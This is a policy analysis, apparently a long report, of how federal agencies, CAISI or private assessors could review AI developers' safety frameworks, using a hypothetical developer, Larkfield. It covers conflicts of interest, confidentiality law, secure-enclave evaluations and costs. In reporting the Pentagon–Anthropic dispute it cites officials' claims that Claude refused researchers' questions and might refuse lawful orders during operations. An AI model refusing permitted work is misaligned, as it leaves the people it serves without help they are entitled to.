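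Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded its products from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

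The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a live operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government also argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software, but dropped the claim that the company could do this to the government's version of Claude once it was deployed.

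Anthropic said the government was punishing it for keeping its limits and speaking publicly about them. Seventeen former senior national security officials supported its case in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued the Pentagon had found its reasons after the decision, noting that Hegseth had announced it four days before making the formal finding on 3 March. They also pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model.

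The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation because it breached the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe explains that the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. The majority held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

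In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider its September ruling, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The ruling still stood on 18 November, when the government urged the full court to deny the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

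Officials who see a supplier's limits as a defect are badly placed to judge whether it has enough of them, though the Pentagon may well be right that a commander needs a model that won't refuse a lawful order. Suppose Larkfield's framework required it to keep its cyber safeguards on for every customer. A military reviewer who wanted them off could mark the framework down as unworkable, or quietly agree a weaker version with Larkfield, which would want to keep the sale.

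The former officials warned that developers may stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. A framework condition would make this worse if one part of the government required Larkfield to have safeguards while another penalised it for applying them.

The benefits agency is unlikely to have this quarrel with Larkfield, but it would have a more ordinary conflict of interest. It needs the model to keep working, and if it found a serious breach, it would have to switch the model off.

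### CAISI and the White House

CAISI isn't buying Larkfield's model, so it has no project of its own to protect. But it is more exposed to political pressure, as the removal of Collin Burns after four days as director in April 2026 suggests.

White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon, the Washington Post reported, according to Tom's Hardware. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job.

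Worrying about a director who would be judging a former employer is reasonable, but Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reported objection was only to Anthropic. A general rule against recent employees of AI companies would have protected CAISI's independence better than removing someone over ties to a company the administration was fighting. The next director might reasonably conclude that a favourable finding about Anthropic would hurt their career.

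Critics have a similar worry about the request that CAISI's staff report informally to the White House. They fear that the White House could get the centre to change or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Two former officials described the request to the Associated Press in November, speaking anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, and the article gives no example of an altered finding.

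Others told the Associated Press that being closer to President Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because CAISI is small and can't compel anyone. If the President's staff backed its verdict on Larkfield, a contracting officer would find that verdict harder to ignore, and Larkfield would hesitate to withhold a model.

But that support might disappear as soon as CAISI reached a conclusion the White House disliked. If CAISI reviewed frameworks for the whole government, pressure on one office could change the verdict for all three of Larkfield's customers. Three separate agencies would be harder to pressure at once, though they answer to the same President.

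CAISI also has some reason to keep developers happy. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be well meant, but a reviewer whose budget depends partly on a company's lobbying risks losing that support if it fails the company's framework.

### Testing the remedies

Several remedies could make private assessors more independent. AB 1405, the California law that will require AI auditors to register, also restricts who may do an audit. Federal purchasing rules have long required contracting officers to look for organisational conflicts of interest, in which a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government. Developers could also be required to change assessors every few years. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the most ambitious remedy, a federal body that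 would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to audits.

The table tests each remedy against Larkfield's four kinds of influence.

| Remedy | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Can Larkfield drop a strict assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield, but the report must disclose important gaps | Yes |
| Federal conflict rules, where an agency hires the assessor | The agency | The agency | Larkfield, unless its contract guarantees access | No |
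| Rotation | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield | Yes, unless the term is fixed |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A pool of industry fees | Larkfield, unless its contract guarantees access | Not directly, but it could leave a voluntary scheme |

**AB 1405** bars an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, according to Mondaq. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The engineer who designed Larkfield's safeguards therefore couldn't join an assessor and approve them six months later.

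These rules are sensible, but they don't address the main problem, which is the audit fee. The ban on financial interests could in theory cover the fee, but it probably doesn't, because the law expects auditors to sell audits. Mondaq also describes no cooling-off period before auditors can join a company they audited, so an auditor who hoped to work at Larkfield might still be tempted to review it leniently.

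**Federal conflict rules.** Judging a paying client's work for the government is a standard example of an organisational conflict of interest. If an agency hired an assessor to review Larkfield, the contracting officer could ask what other work the assessor did for Larkfield and reject the assessor if that work raised concerns. But the rules mainly cover the government's own contractors. If Larkfield hired the assessor, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP, the agency would need to write similar restrictions into Larkfield's contract. The rules also don't address the agency's own wish to get the model quickly.

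Rotating assessors addresses conflicts that come from familiarity more than those that come from payment. American law requires the partner leading a public company's audit to rotate, and Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on such rules as mixed. One study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change, perhaps because a new partner noticed old mistakes. The drawback is that a new auditor has to learn the company from the beginning.

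The larger weakness is that, even under Gujarat's three-year limit, an auditor that has to leave one client still wants the next one to hire it. With so few AI assessors, rotation could also replace a team that understands Larkfield's systems with one that doesn't. Keeping the same organisation but changing the person who leads the review every few years would lose less knowledge.

**The clearinghouse** is the closest of the four to the Gujarat reform, because the developer neither chooses its auditor nor pays it directly. Its main weakness is that the industry fees would be opt-in. If Larkfield disliked the auditors it kept getting, it could stop taking part, and a clearinghouse that lost several developers might run short of money. Agencies could prevent this by requiring their contractors to join.

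Random re-checks would strengthen the scheme. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on each other, since a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Raji and colleagues also cite a study that found financial auditors did better work if the American audit regulator could inspect them than if it couldn't.

A federal clearinghouse would bring back the risk of political interference, because officials could assign a lenient auditor to a company the White House liked. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns of growing partisan influence on agencies and argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained their independence. Choosing at random among qualified assessors would leave officials less room for favouritism than assigning them case by case.

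None of these remedies does much about an agency's or the White House's own interests. An agency could keep its reviewer outside the office that wants the model and require a written finding before anyone decides whether to buy. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, though the courts might not let Congress protect the director from dismissal. CAISI could also publish its verdicts, with secret parts removed, so outsiders could see whether it treated similar frameworks differently. The agency could still buy from Larkfield after a bad review, but its officials would have to explain why.

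## How can a reviewer see confidential material without exposing it?

A reviewer must see confidential material even if the published verdict leaves it out. An adherence review depends on some of the most sensitive material an AI company has, including records that could help a thief, a competitor or a foreign government.

### What a leak would do

| Material the reviewer needs | Harm to the company | Harm to public safety | Harm to national security |
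|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased test results | Competitors learn what its next model can do | Criminals learn which dangerous tasks the model does well | Foreign governments learn how far American models have advanced |
| Safeguard designs | Competitors copy them | Users learn how to get around the filters | Foreign hackers turn the public model on American targets |
| Incident logs | Lawsuits, embarrassment and exposed customer data | Accounts of past misuse show others how to repeat it | Logs may reveal what military users asked the model |
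| Security arrangements | Thieves find a way to steal the model | A thief can run a stolen model without safeguards | A foreign state steals the model or tampers with the version agencies use |
| Access to the model | A copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives away most of its investment | A version without safeguards helps anyone who obtains it | A hostile government gains the same abilities |

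Of the harms in the table, only embarrassment gives the public no reason to want secrecy. A reviewer can also avoid some of the risk by requesting less material. To find out whether Larkfield tested its safeguards before release, the reviewer needs the dates in the logs but not the customers' conversations.

Reviewers also need to keep some material secret, because a hacking test is spoiled if its questions leak into the model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined.

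### What the law protects in government hands

An agency and CAISI would hold Larkfield's material under the same basic laws. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authority. An official who does so loses their job and can go to prison for up to a year.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), by contrast, lets anyone request an agency's records. Its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. Many courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

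According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, so an agency would be wise to give Larkfield one in writing before receiving any documents.

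Larkfield's safeguard designs and internal test results would very probably qualify. Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold them, but courts have generally read the Trade Secrets Act as forbidding their release. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the wider exemption could make some companies more willing to share information.

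However, Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from Larkfield. If CAISI ran its own hacking test, the result would be the government's own information, and the exemption might protect only the parts that revealed something Larkfield had supplied. Other exemptions, such as the one for classified information, might cover the rest.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together, can fill some of this gap. Federal law bars the laboratory from disclosing the partner's confidential information. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. But a review under a purchasing contract isn't obviously joint research, so Larkfield shouldn't assume it would get this protection. The agency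 can't provide it just by promising it in the contract, because a contract doesn't override FOIA.

### What an assessor's contract protects

The Trade Secrets Act is aimed at federal officials, so Larkfield would rely mainly on a non-disclosure agreement if it gave its records to a private assessor. The assessor would typically promise to use the material only for the review, store it securely, and return or destroy it afterwards. Larkfield could sue if the assessor broke the agreement.

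A confidentiality agreement can bar the assessor from publishing almost anything, including a bad verdict. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators usually negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, and that sometimes nobody discloses who the evaluator was. Federal law protects a person who confidentially reveals a trade secret to an official to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection might not help an assessor who found only that Larkfield broke a promise in its framework.

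Some outside testers work under better terms. SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and mark confidential business information for removal, but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. It also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. OpenAI has also disclosed more about its terms for outside testers. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews drafts only to stop the release of proprietary or risky information.

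Those terms still allow disputes over what is proprietary. Larkfield could claim that the date of its safeguard test was a business secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disagreements about redactions, and a federal contract could name the arbitrator in advance.

A non-disclosure agreement binds only the parties that sign it, so it doesn't block a valid subpoena from a court or Congress. The agreement can require the assessor to warn Larkfield about a subpoena, and Larkfield could then ask a court to narrow the demand or seal the documents. A contracting officer has no general power to demand files from an assessor that Larkfield hired. Larkfield's contract with the agency would have to give the officer a right to them, and the assessor's agreement with Larkfield would have to allow the assessor to share them. An agency's inspector general, however, can subpoena documents.

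FOIA doesn't normally cover a private assessor's files, but once the assessor sends a report to an agency, the agency's copy is a government record that anyone can request. Larkfield might therefore prefer that the agency receive only a short verdict, but the agency would then be less able to judge the review.

### Reading rooms and cleared staff

The simplest precaution is for the reviewer to read the documents at Larkfield's office, on a monitored computer, and take away only notes that contain no protected details. Brundage and colleagues compare this with company mergers, where a "clean team" examines the target company's secrets in an isolated "clean room" and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

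Rivals share secrets this way during mergers, but if the reading room were at Larkfield, the company could watch which files the reviewer opened and guess what the reviewer suspected. It would be safer for the reviewer to request a broad set of records and choose the sample in private.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the work, so that one auditor sees the security arrangements and another sees the decision records. A leak would then expose less, but the lead auditor would have to know enough about both parts to notice a contradiction between them.

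Security clearances are useful when the evidence includes government secrets. CAISI already has agreements that allow classified testing, an advantage over most private assessors. But a reviewer with a clearance may not know how to interpret a safeguard test, and most of Larkfield's records would be commercially sensitive rather than classified.

The test environment also has to be secure, because an assessor with a login to a model without safeguards is an attractive target for hackers. After incidents in outside cyber evaluations in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of evaluators on isolation and login credentials.

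### Testing a model without handing it over

Outside testing usually requires one side to expose its secrets. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either evaluators send their questions to the developer, which might read them, or the developer hands over its weights and risks losing them.

A "double-blind" evaluation puts both inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

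1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
2. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
3. Each side inspects the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
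4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user.

In a 2024 trial of secure enclaves with Anthropic and the British institute, the non-profit OpenMined used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data as stand-ins for real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took about 28 minutes. The computation took little more than a minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

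In 2026 Google let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in the same way. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

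That is a real achievement, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy had limits. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. Google was also both the developer under test and the cloud provider, and the setup relied on its services to verify the enclave. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust it to some extent.

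Larger models also need many chips working together, which the pilot did not attempt. It is unclear how well enclaves withstand a determined attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) called their robustness uncertain and suggested that secure evaluations might require new chips.

In March 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined to study these methods for evaluations in which the data, model or test must stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The research is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement only describes a plan, so the best evidence that the technique works still comes from the Google pilot.

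For Larkfield, an enclave could help determine whether the model is above the cyber threshold without exposing the reviewer's test. It couldn't replace interviews with engineers or find a missing approval. It might help with records, since EleutherAI and OpenMined have used the same software, PySyft, to let outsiders study a private training dataset without revealing it. A reviewer could perhaps use an enclave to get the dates of Larkfield's safeguard tests. But the enclave would process only the logs Larkfield uploaded, so it couldn't show whether Larkfield had left some out.

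### How secrecy can hide a weak review

The more securely a reviewer keeps Larkfield's secrets, the harder it is for anyone else to notice a bad review, because a careless assessor could publish the same "We found no material breach" as a careful one. CAISI's halt in publication and the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 also make bad reviews by the government harder to notice.

In *Argus Leader*, Justice Breyer agreed that the old test for competitive harm was too strict, but he wanted companies to show some genuine harm to their economic or business interests, beyond embarrassment. Otherwise, he warned, a law meant to expose dealings between government and business would be "unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". A framework review carries much the same risk, because Larkfield would want to hide a failed safeguard test and an agency that depended on the model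 might be happy to help.

Federal buying schemes may be especially prone to this. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three ways to enforce security standards on AI developers. Two of them, a government mandate and an industry certification, include public disclosure of violations as a penalty. The third, in which the government authorises developers for federal use, does not.

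According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for as much openness as possible while withholding details such as dangerous datasets and ways to defeat safeguards. That seems about right for framework reviews, provided reviewers are also open about their methods. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's employee survey by reading the questions, and a summary of the result alone would have hidden them.

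Some facts can never be public, so someone besides the original reviewer should be able to see them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors document their work well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to check it. They also say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Under that rule, Larkfield couldn't improve its verdict by withholding its worst records.

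### Who would see what at Larkfield

Suppose the logs show that Larkfield's model crossed the cyber threshold on 2 March and reached the dam operator on 16 March, but the safeguard tests didn't end until 20 March. The testers also found a way around one filter. Larkfield has broken its promise, and the reviewer has to prove this without publishing instructions for an attack.

| | Larkfield | Reviewer | Contracting officer | Public |
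|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and approval emails | Everything | The originals, in a reading room | The three dates and who approved the release | That the release came before the tests ended |
| The flaw in the filter | Full details | Full details | How serious it is and which uses it affects | That a serious flaw exists, with more detail after Larkfield fixes it |
| The reviewer's private hacking test | The overall score | Questions, answers and score | The score and what it means | Whether the model is above the threshold |
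| Model weights | Its own copy | No copy, only the ability to run tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| The report | A draft, to correct errors and mark secrets | The full report | The full report, except for details that would help an attacker | A summary naming the reviewer, what it examined, what Larkfield refused to show, its confidence and its verdict |

The order of events can be published even if Larkfield objects, because the dam operator already knows when it received the model and a hacker can't use the date a test ended. The filter's design could help a hacker, but the contracting officer can suspend the model without seeing the design.

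The officer may need more evidence if Larkfield challenges the decision to end its contract. A court can examine confidential records under seal, but only if they still exist. If the originals stay in Larkfield's reading room, Larkfield could alter or delete them before the hearing. The contract should therefore require Larkfield to give someone it doesn't control a sealed copy of everything the reviewer relied on.

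## What would each option cost, and how long would it take?

Precautions such as reading rooms and sealed copies of the evidence make a review more expensive. Judging by the few estimates available, a serious check on whether Larkfield follows its framework would cost about a million dollars and take months. The government and its suppliers could probably afford that once a year for about a dozen developers. They would struggle to pay if every agency repeated the review, or if Larkfield needed a new one for each model.

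### Who pays for what

| Cost | Each agency reviews | CAISI reviews for everyone | A private assessor reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | The agency | CAISI | Larkfield, through the assessor's fee |
| Expertise and secure facilities | Each agency separately | CAISI, once | The assessor, which passes the cost on in its fees |
| Larkfield's own preparation | Larkfield, once for each agency | Larkfield, once | Larkfield, once |
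| Checking the reviewer | The agency's inspector general | The Commerce Department's inspector general and Congress | An accreditor, paid by assessors or the government |
| Delay | The agency and Larkfield | Larkfield and every agency waiting for the verdict | Larkfield and every agency waiting for the report |

Larkfield would try to recover an assessor's fee from its customers. Some federal contracts reimburse a company's costs, which can include a share of overheads such as audits. Under a fixed-price contract, Larkfield would factor the fee into its price. If the audit cost $1 million and Larkfield expected $20 million in federal sales, it could recover the whole fee by charging the government 5% more. It might raise its price by less if a competitor could undercut it, or if its private customers valued the audit enough to pay towards it.

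With only $2 million in federal sales, Larkfield would have to raise its prices by half, and it might stop selling to the government instead. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a pool of industry fees, which would reduce the burden on Larkfield by spreading the cost across developers.

### What similar reviews cost

Brundage and colleagues give the best estimate for AI, though they stress that it is very uncertain. They estimate that an audit at the first of their four assurance levels would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The second level, the lowest at which an adherence review would be useful, might cost $1 million or more, and the top two could cost several million dollars a year. Automation might lower these costs, but auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the dangers grow.

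The Pentagon published much more detailed estimates for CMMC in the Federal Register (2024). It put the cost of a third-party certificate at $104,670 for a small company and $117,768 for a larger one, over the three years the certificate lasts. The assessor's fee is only $31,234 of the total for a small company and $52,056 for a larger one. Most of the rest pays for the company's staff and consultants to gather evidence and take part in the assessment. At a larger company, employees would spend more than 600 hours on this work.

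Companies that assess themselves also have to do much of this work, which costs an estimated $37,196 or $48,827 depending on their size. Hiring an independent assessor therefore adds a little under $70,000.

These figures understate the cost of a framework review, because a CMMC assessor works through a fixed list in 120 to 200 hours. By contrast, the six people Apollo Research is placing inside OpenAI for four months will work roughly 4,000 hours in total. At the $260 an hour that the Pentagon assumed for outside assessors, their work would cost just over $1 million, close to Brundage and colleagues' figure for the second level. AI specialists probably charge more, and Apollo is looking at only one kind of danger.

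The CMMC estimates also leave out the cost of meeting the 110 security requirements, since contractors should have met them already. The Pentagon did include compliance costs for its most sensitive work, where it was adding new requirements. It estimated that a larger company would spend $21.1 million on the extra protections and another $4.12 million a year to maintain them, but only about $39,000 on the government's assessment. Similarly, if a reviewer persuaded Larkfield that its safeguards were too weak, building better ones might cost far more than the review.

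The Pentagon estimated the total cost of the CMMC rule at about $4 billion a year, according to GAO, but that programme covers a very large number of companies. Twelve AI audits at $1 million each would cost $12 million, or 0.3% as much.

For FedRAMP, the figures are harder to use. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports on six agencies and 13 cloud providers, which could mostly give only estimates. Nearly all the agencies' estimates for sponsoring one service fell between $69,000 and $400,000. Eight providers put their costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million, but they counted different things. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its systems. The White House budget office hadn't told agencies which costs to track.

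A review costs the government money even when a private assessor does it. Under FedRAMP, the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent an average of $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored, even though the providers hired the assessors. An agency that received an assessor's report on Larkfield would also have to pay someone to read it, ask questions and decide what to do.

The new state laws offer little help in estimating costs. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on enrolling AI auditors, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate gives an idea of the cost of overseeing auditors, but not the price of an audit. It was also based on an earlier version of the bill, so it may not apply to the register that became law. Illinois doesn't appear to have published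 an official estimate for the annual audits it will require, though MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* notes that large developers there will also pay regulatory fees.

### When a central reviewer becomes cheaper

Some review costs don't recur with each company. A commenter quoted in *Required Evaluations*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, said AI evaluations are expensive because they require technical and legal expertise, knowledge of how people will use the system, data preparation, and computing power. A central reviewer could hire one team of lawyers and build one hacking test to use for every developer, while separate agencies would each have to pay for their own.

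Suppose *n* agencies each buy from the same *m* contractors, and one review costs *c*. The yearly cost of each option is then:

- Separate agency reviews: *n* × *m* × *c*
- A central reviewer: *F* + *m* × *c*, where *F* is the fixed cost of its specialists and facilities
- Private assessors: *m* × fee + oversight

The central reviewer is cheaper than separate reviews when *n* × *m* × *c* is greater than *F* + *m* × *c*. Rearranged, that gives:

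*n* > 1 + *F* / (*m* × *c*)

The table applies this to three agencies and ten contractors. All the inputs are invented, though the costs of the two deeper reviews are in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The central reviewer's fixed costs are $6 million a year. Private assessors charge 30% more than a review costs the government, and overseeing them costs $1 million a year.

| | Completeness review | Adequacy review | Adherence review |
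|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one review (*c*) | $5,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |
| Three agencies reviewing separately | $150,000 | $9 million | $30 million |
| Central reviewer | $6.05 million | $9 million | $16 million |
| Private assessors | $1.07 million | $4.9 million | $14 million |
| Number of agencies at which a central reviewer becomes cheaper than separate reviews | 122 | 4 | 2 |

The case for a single shared review gets stronger as the review gets deeper. Agencies can each check for missing elements at almost no cost, but even two agencies would waste money if both ran a full adherence review of the same ten companies.

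The result for completeness reviews is exaggerated, because working through a checklist doesn't require a $6 million team. A central office that cost $200,000 a year would be cheaper than separate agency reviews once six agencies were involved. The formula also understates the agencies' costs for deeper reviews, since it assumes that they already employ people who can do the work. If each agency had to spend $2 million a year on specialists, a central reviewer would be cheaper for adequacy reviews with only two agencies. Counting Larkfield's preparation, which it would have to repeat for each agency, would further strengthen the case for a central reviewer.

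In practice, different agencies buy from different companies, so *n* should be the average number of agencies that buy from each contractor. A developer with only one federal customer gains nothing from centralised review.

The real value of *F* is hard to estimate. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its AI readiness tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan, far more than its present budget. Reviewing a dozen frameworks should cost much less, especially if the reviewers could share CAISI's existing laboratories and staff.

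Private assessors look cheaper than a central reviewer for the two deeper reviews, but the difference depends heavily on how much oversight the assessors need. If the government spent $3 million a year observing assessors and repeating some of their tests, the two options would cost the same for adherence reviews. Cheaper oversight would save money but risk approving assessors who can't do the job.

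The Pentagon uses private assessors mainly because it has too many contractors to assess itself, and that reason also doesn't apply here. It said its own specialists couldn't visit some 220,000 contractors and subcontractors every three years, and were better suited to a small group doing high-priority work. Those specialists had assessed 357 organisations by October 2024. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so the government could review them itself if it could hire the right people.

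### How long reviews take

The Pentagon estimates that a CMMC assessment takes each member of the assessor's team about 40 hours, or one working week, but contractors may wait much longer for an assessor to become available. The Pentagon expected private assessors to examine only 135 medium and large companies in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. It also warned that limited government resources could affect the scheduling of assessments by its own staff, so keeping the work inside government would not necessarily avoid a queue.

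FedRAMP's board, agencies and providers have all contributed to its delays. One provider told GAO it had waited several months for the board to answer requests for an update. Another said that agencies kept replacing the officials who approve services, and each new official had to catch up. The Department of Veterans Affairs complained that providers were slow to answer its questions. GAO warns that these accounts may not be typical.

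The government can also create a queue by changing the rules too early. In September 2024 the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability complained that the administration had closed one route to FedRAMP authorisation before a replacement was ready, leaving companies that had already invested in the process with no clear way to complete it. A framework requirement could cause the same problem if it took effect before anyone could do the reviews.

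Reviews of AI companies take longer than a CMMC assessment. METR's work on Anthropic's risk report took about seven weeks, and Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second assurance level to take months. GSA's AI clause gives agencies 30 days' notice of a new model, which is enough time for a completeness review and perhaps for checking a few dates. An agency that waited for a full adherence review could receive the results after Larkfield had replaced the model.

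The simplest way to avoid this delay is to review the company before anyone wants to buy from it. Under CMMC, contracting officers look up a company's status in a Pentagon database instead of ordering a new assessment for each contract. If Larkfield had a current review on file, the dam operator would only need to ask what had changed since then.

### What should trigger a new review

A review could cover the company, its framework or each model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should check each part of a company as often as that part changes. They suggest reviewing governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would track things that can change at any moment, such as how a model behaves for its users.

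For Larkfield, this would mean a full adherence review every year. If Larkfield revised its framework, the changed passages would get an adequacy review, since it might have raised its cyber threshold. Each new model would get a short check of whether it is above the threshold, whether the safeguard tests ended before release, and whether Larkfield is supplying the version it tested.

If Larkfield released four models in a year, a full $1 million review of each would cost $4 million. One full review and four short checks, at a hypothetical $50,000 each, would cost $1.2 million. But under the cheaper plan, Larkfield could dismantle its safety team in February and nobody might notice until the next annual review. The contract should therefore let the reviewer return early after a serious incident or a major change in who makes safety decisions.

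Deciding when an updated model counts as a new one is harder. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should trigger another review. If Larkfield decided, it could call a much more capable model a minor update. An agreed test would be harder to get around. Any version that scored well above the last one reviewed would need a new review, whatever Larkfield called it. So would any version with weaker safeguards, including one made for the military.

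Illinois already combines several of these timetables. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must review its framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that large developers will normally send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

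A federal reviewer could save time by starting from these documents and the annual Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must also identify federal laws, regulations or guidance with equivalent requirements, including for independent audits, and that complying with them could satisfy the Illinois rules. A requirement found only in individual contracts might not qualify, so developers could have to pay for two similar audits unless federal officials also put it in a regulation or formal guidance.

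### Small vendors and resellers

Reviews cost small companies proportionately more. The Pentagon estimates that a CMMC certificate costs a small company only 11% less than it costs a larger one, which may have hundreds of times the revenue. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* repeats an official estimate that CMMC will affect 229,818 small entities by its fourth year. A framework requirement for "all AI contractors" could also apply to thousands of companies that have never trained a frontier model.

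Suppose Fernhill, a ten-person company, uses Larkfield's model to build a service that helps the benefits agency answer letters. Its contract is worth $200,000, less than the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates. If Fernhill had to pay for a framework review, it would drop out, and the agency would probably have to buy from a larger company.

Uncertainty about the price would also deter companies. A GAO official told Federal News Network that vendors hesitate to enter FedRAMP when they don't know what it will cost. Mitch and colleagues warn that if a scheme covers only companies that choose to sell to the government, overly strict requirements will drive developers away. They suggest matching the requirements to how sensitive the data is and how much harm a failure could do.

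The government could protect small companies by exempting them. Illinois requires the annual audit only from frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That rule is easy to apply and would spare Fernhill. However, revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model that is excellent at hacking. It would be safer to base exemptions on what a company's models can do. If a start-up's model were above the danger threshold but the company couldn't afford an audit, the government could pay for it.

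Reviewing only the original developer would help resellers more. As a reseller, Fernhill doesn't have Larkfield's logs and can't tell an assessor who approved the model's release, so reviewing Fernhill's paperwork would show almost nothing about whether Larkfield kept its promise. One review of Larkfield could cover every company that sells its model.

FSCAC, the committee that advises the government on FedRAMP, suggested something similar in draft recommendations on cloud security. A small provider would build on a large provider's approved controls, and an assessor would examine only the small provider's own parts. Fernhill would then have to confirm which version of Larkfield's model it uses and report any changes. If it had retrained the model, turned off a filter or connected it to an agency's internal network, a reviewer would need to check that change, because Larkfield's safeguard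 tests might no longer apply.

This works only if Larkfield cooperates. If Larkfield has no federal contracts of its own, the agency's only contract is with Fernhill, which is too small a customer to make Larkfield open its records. The government would then have to persuade Larkfield itself to accept a review, perhaps by refusing to buy any product built on its model until it agreed.

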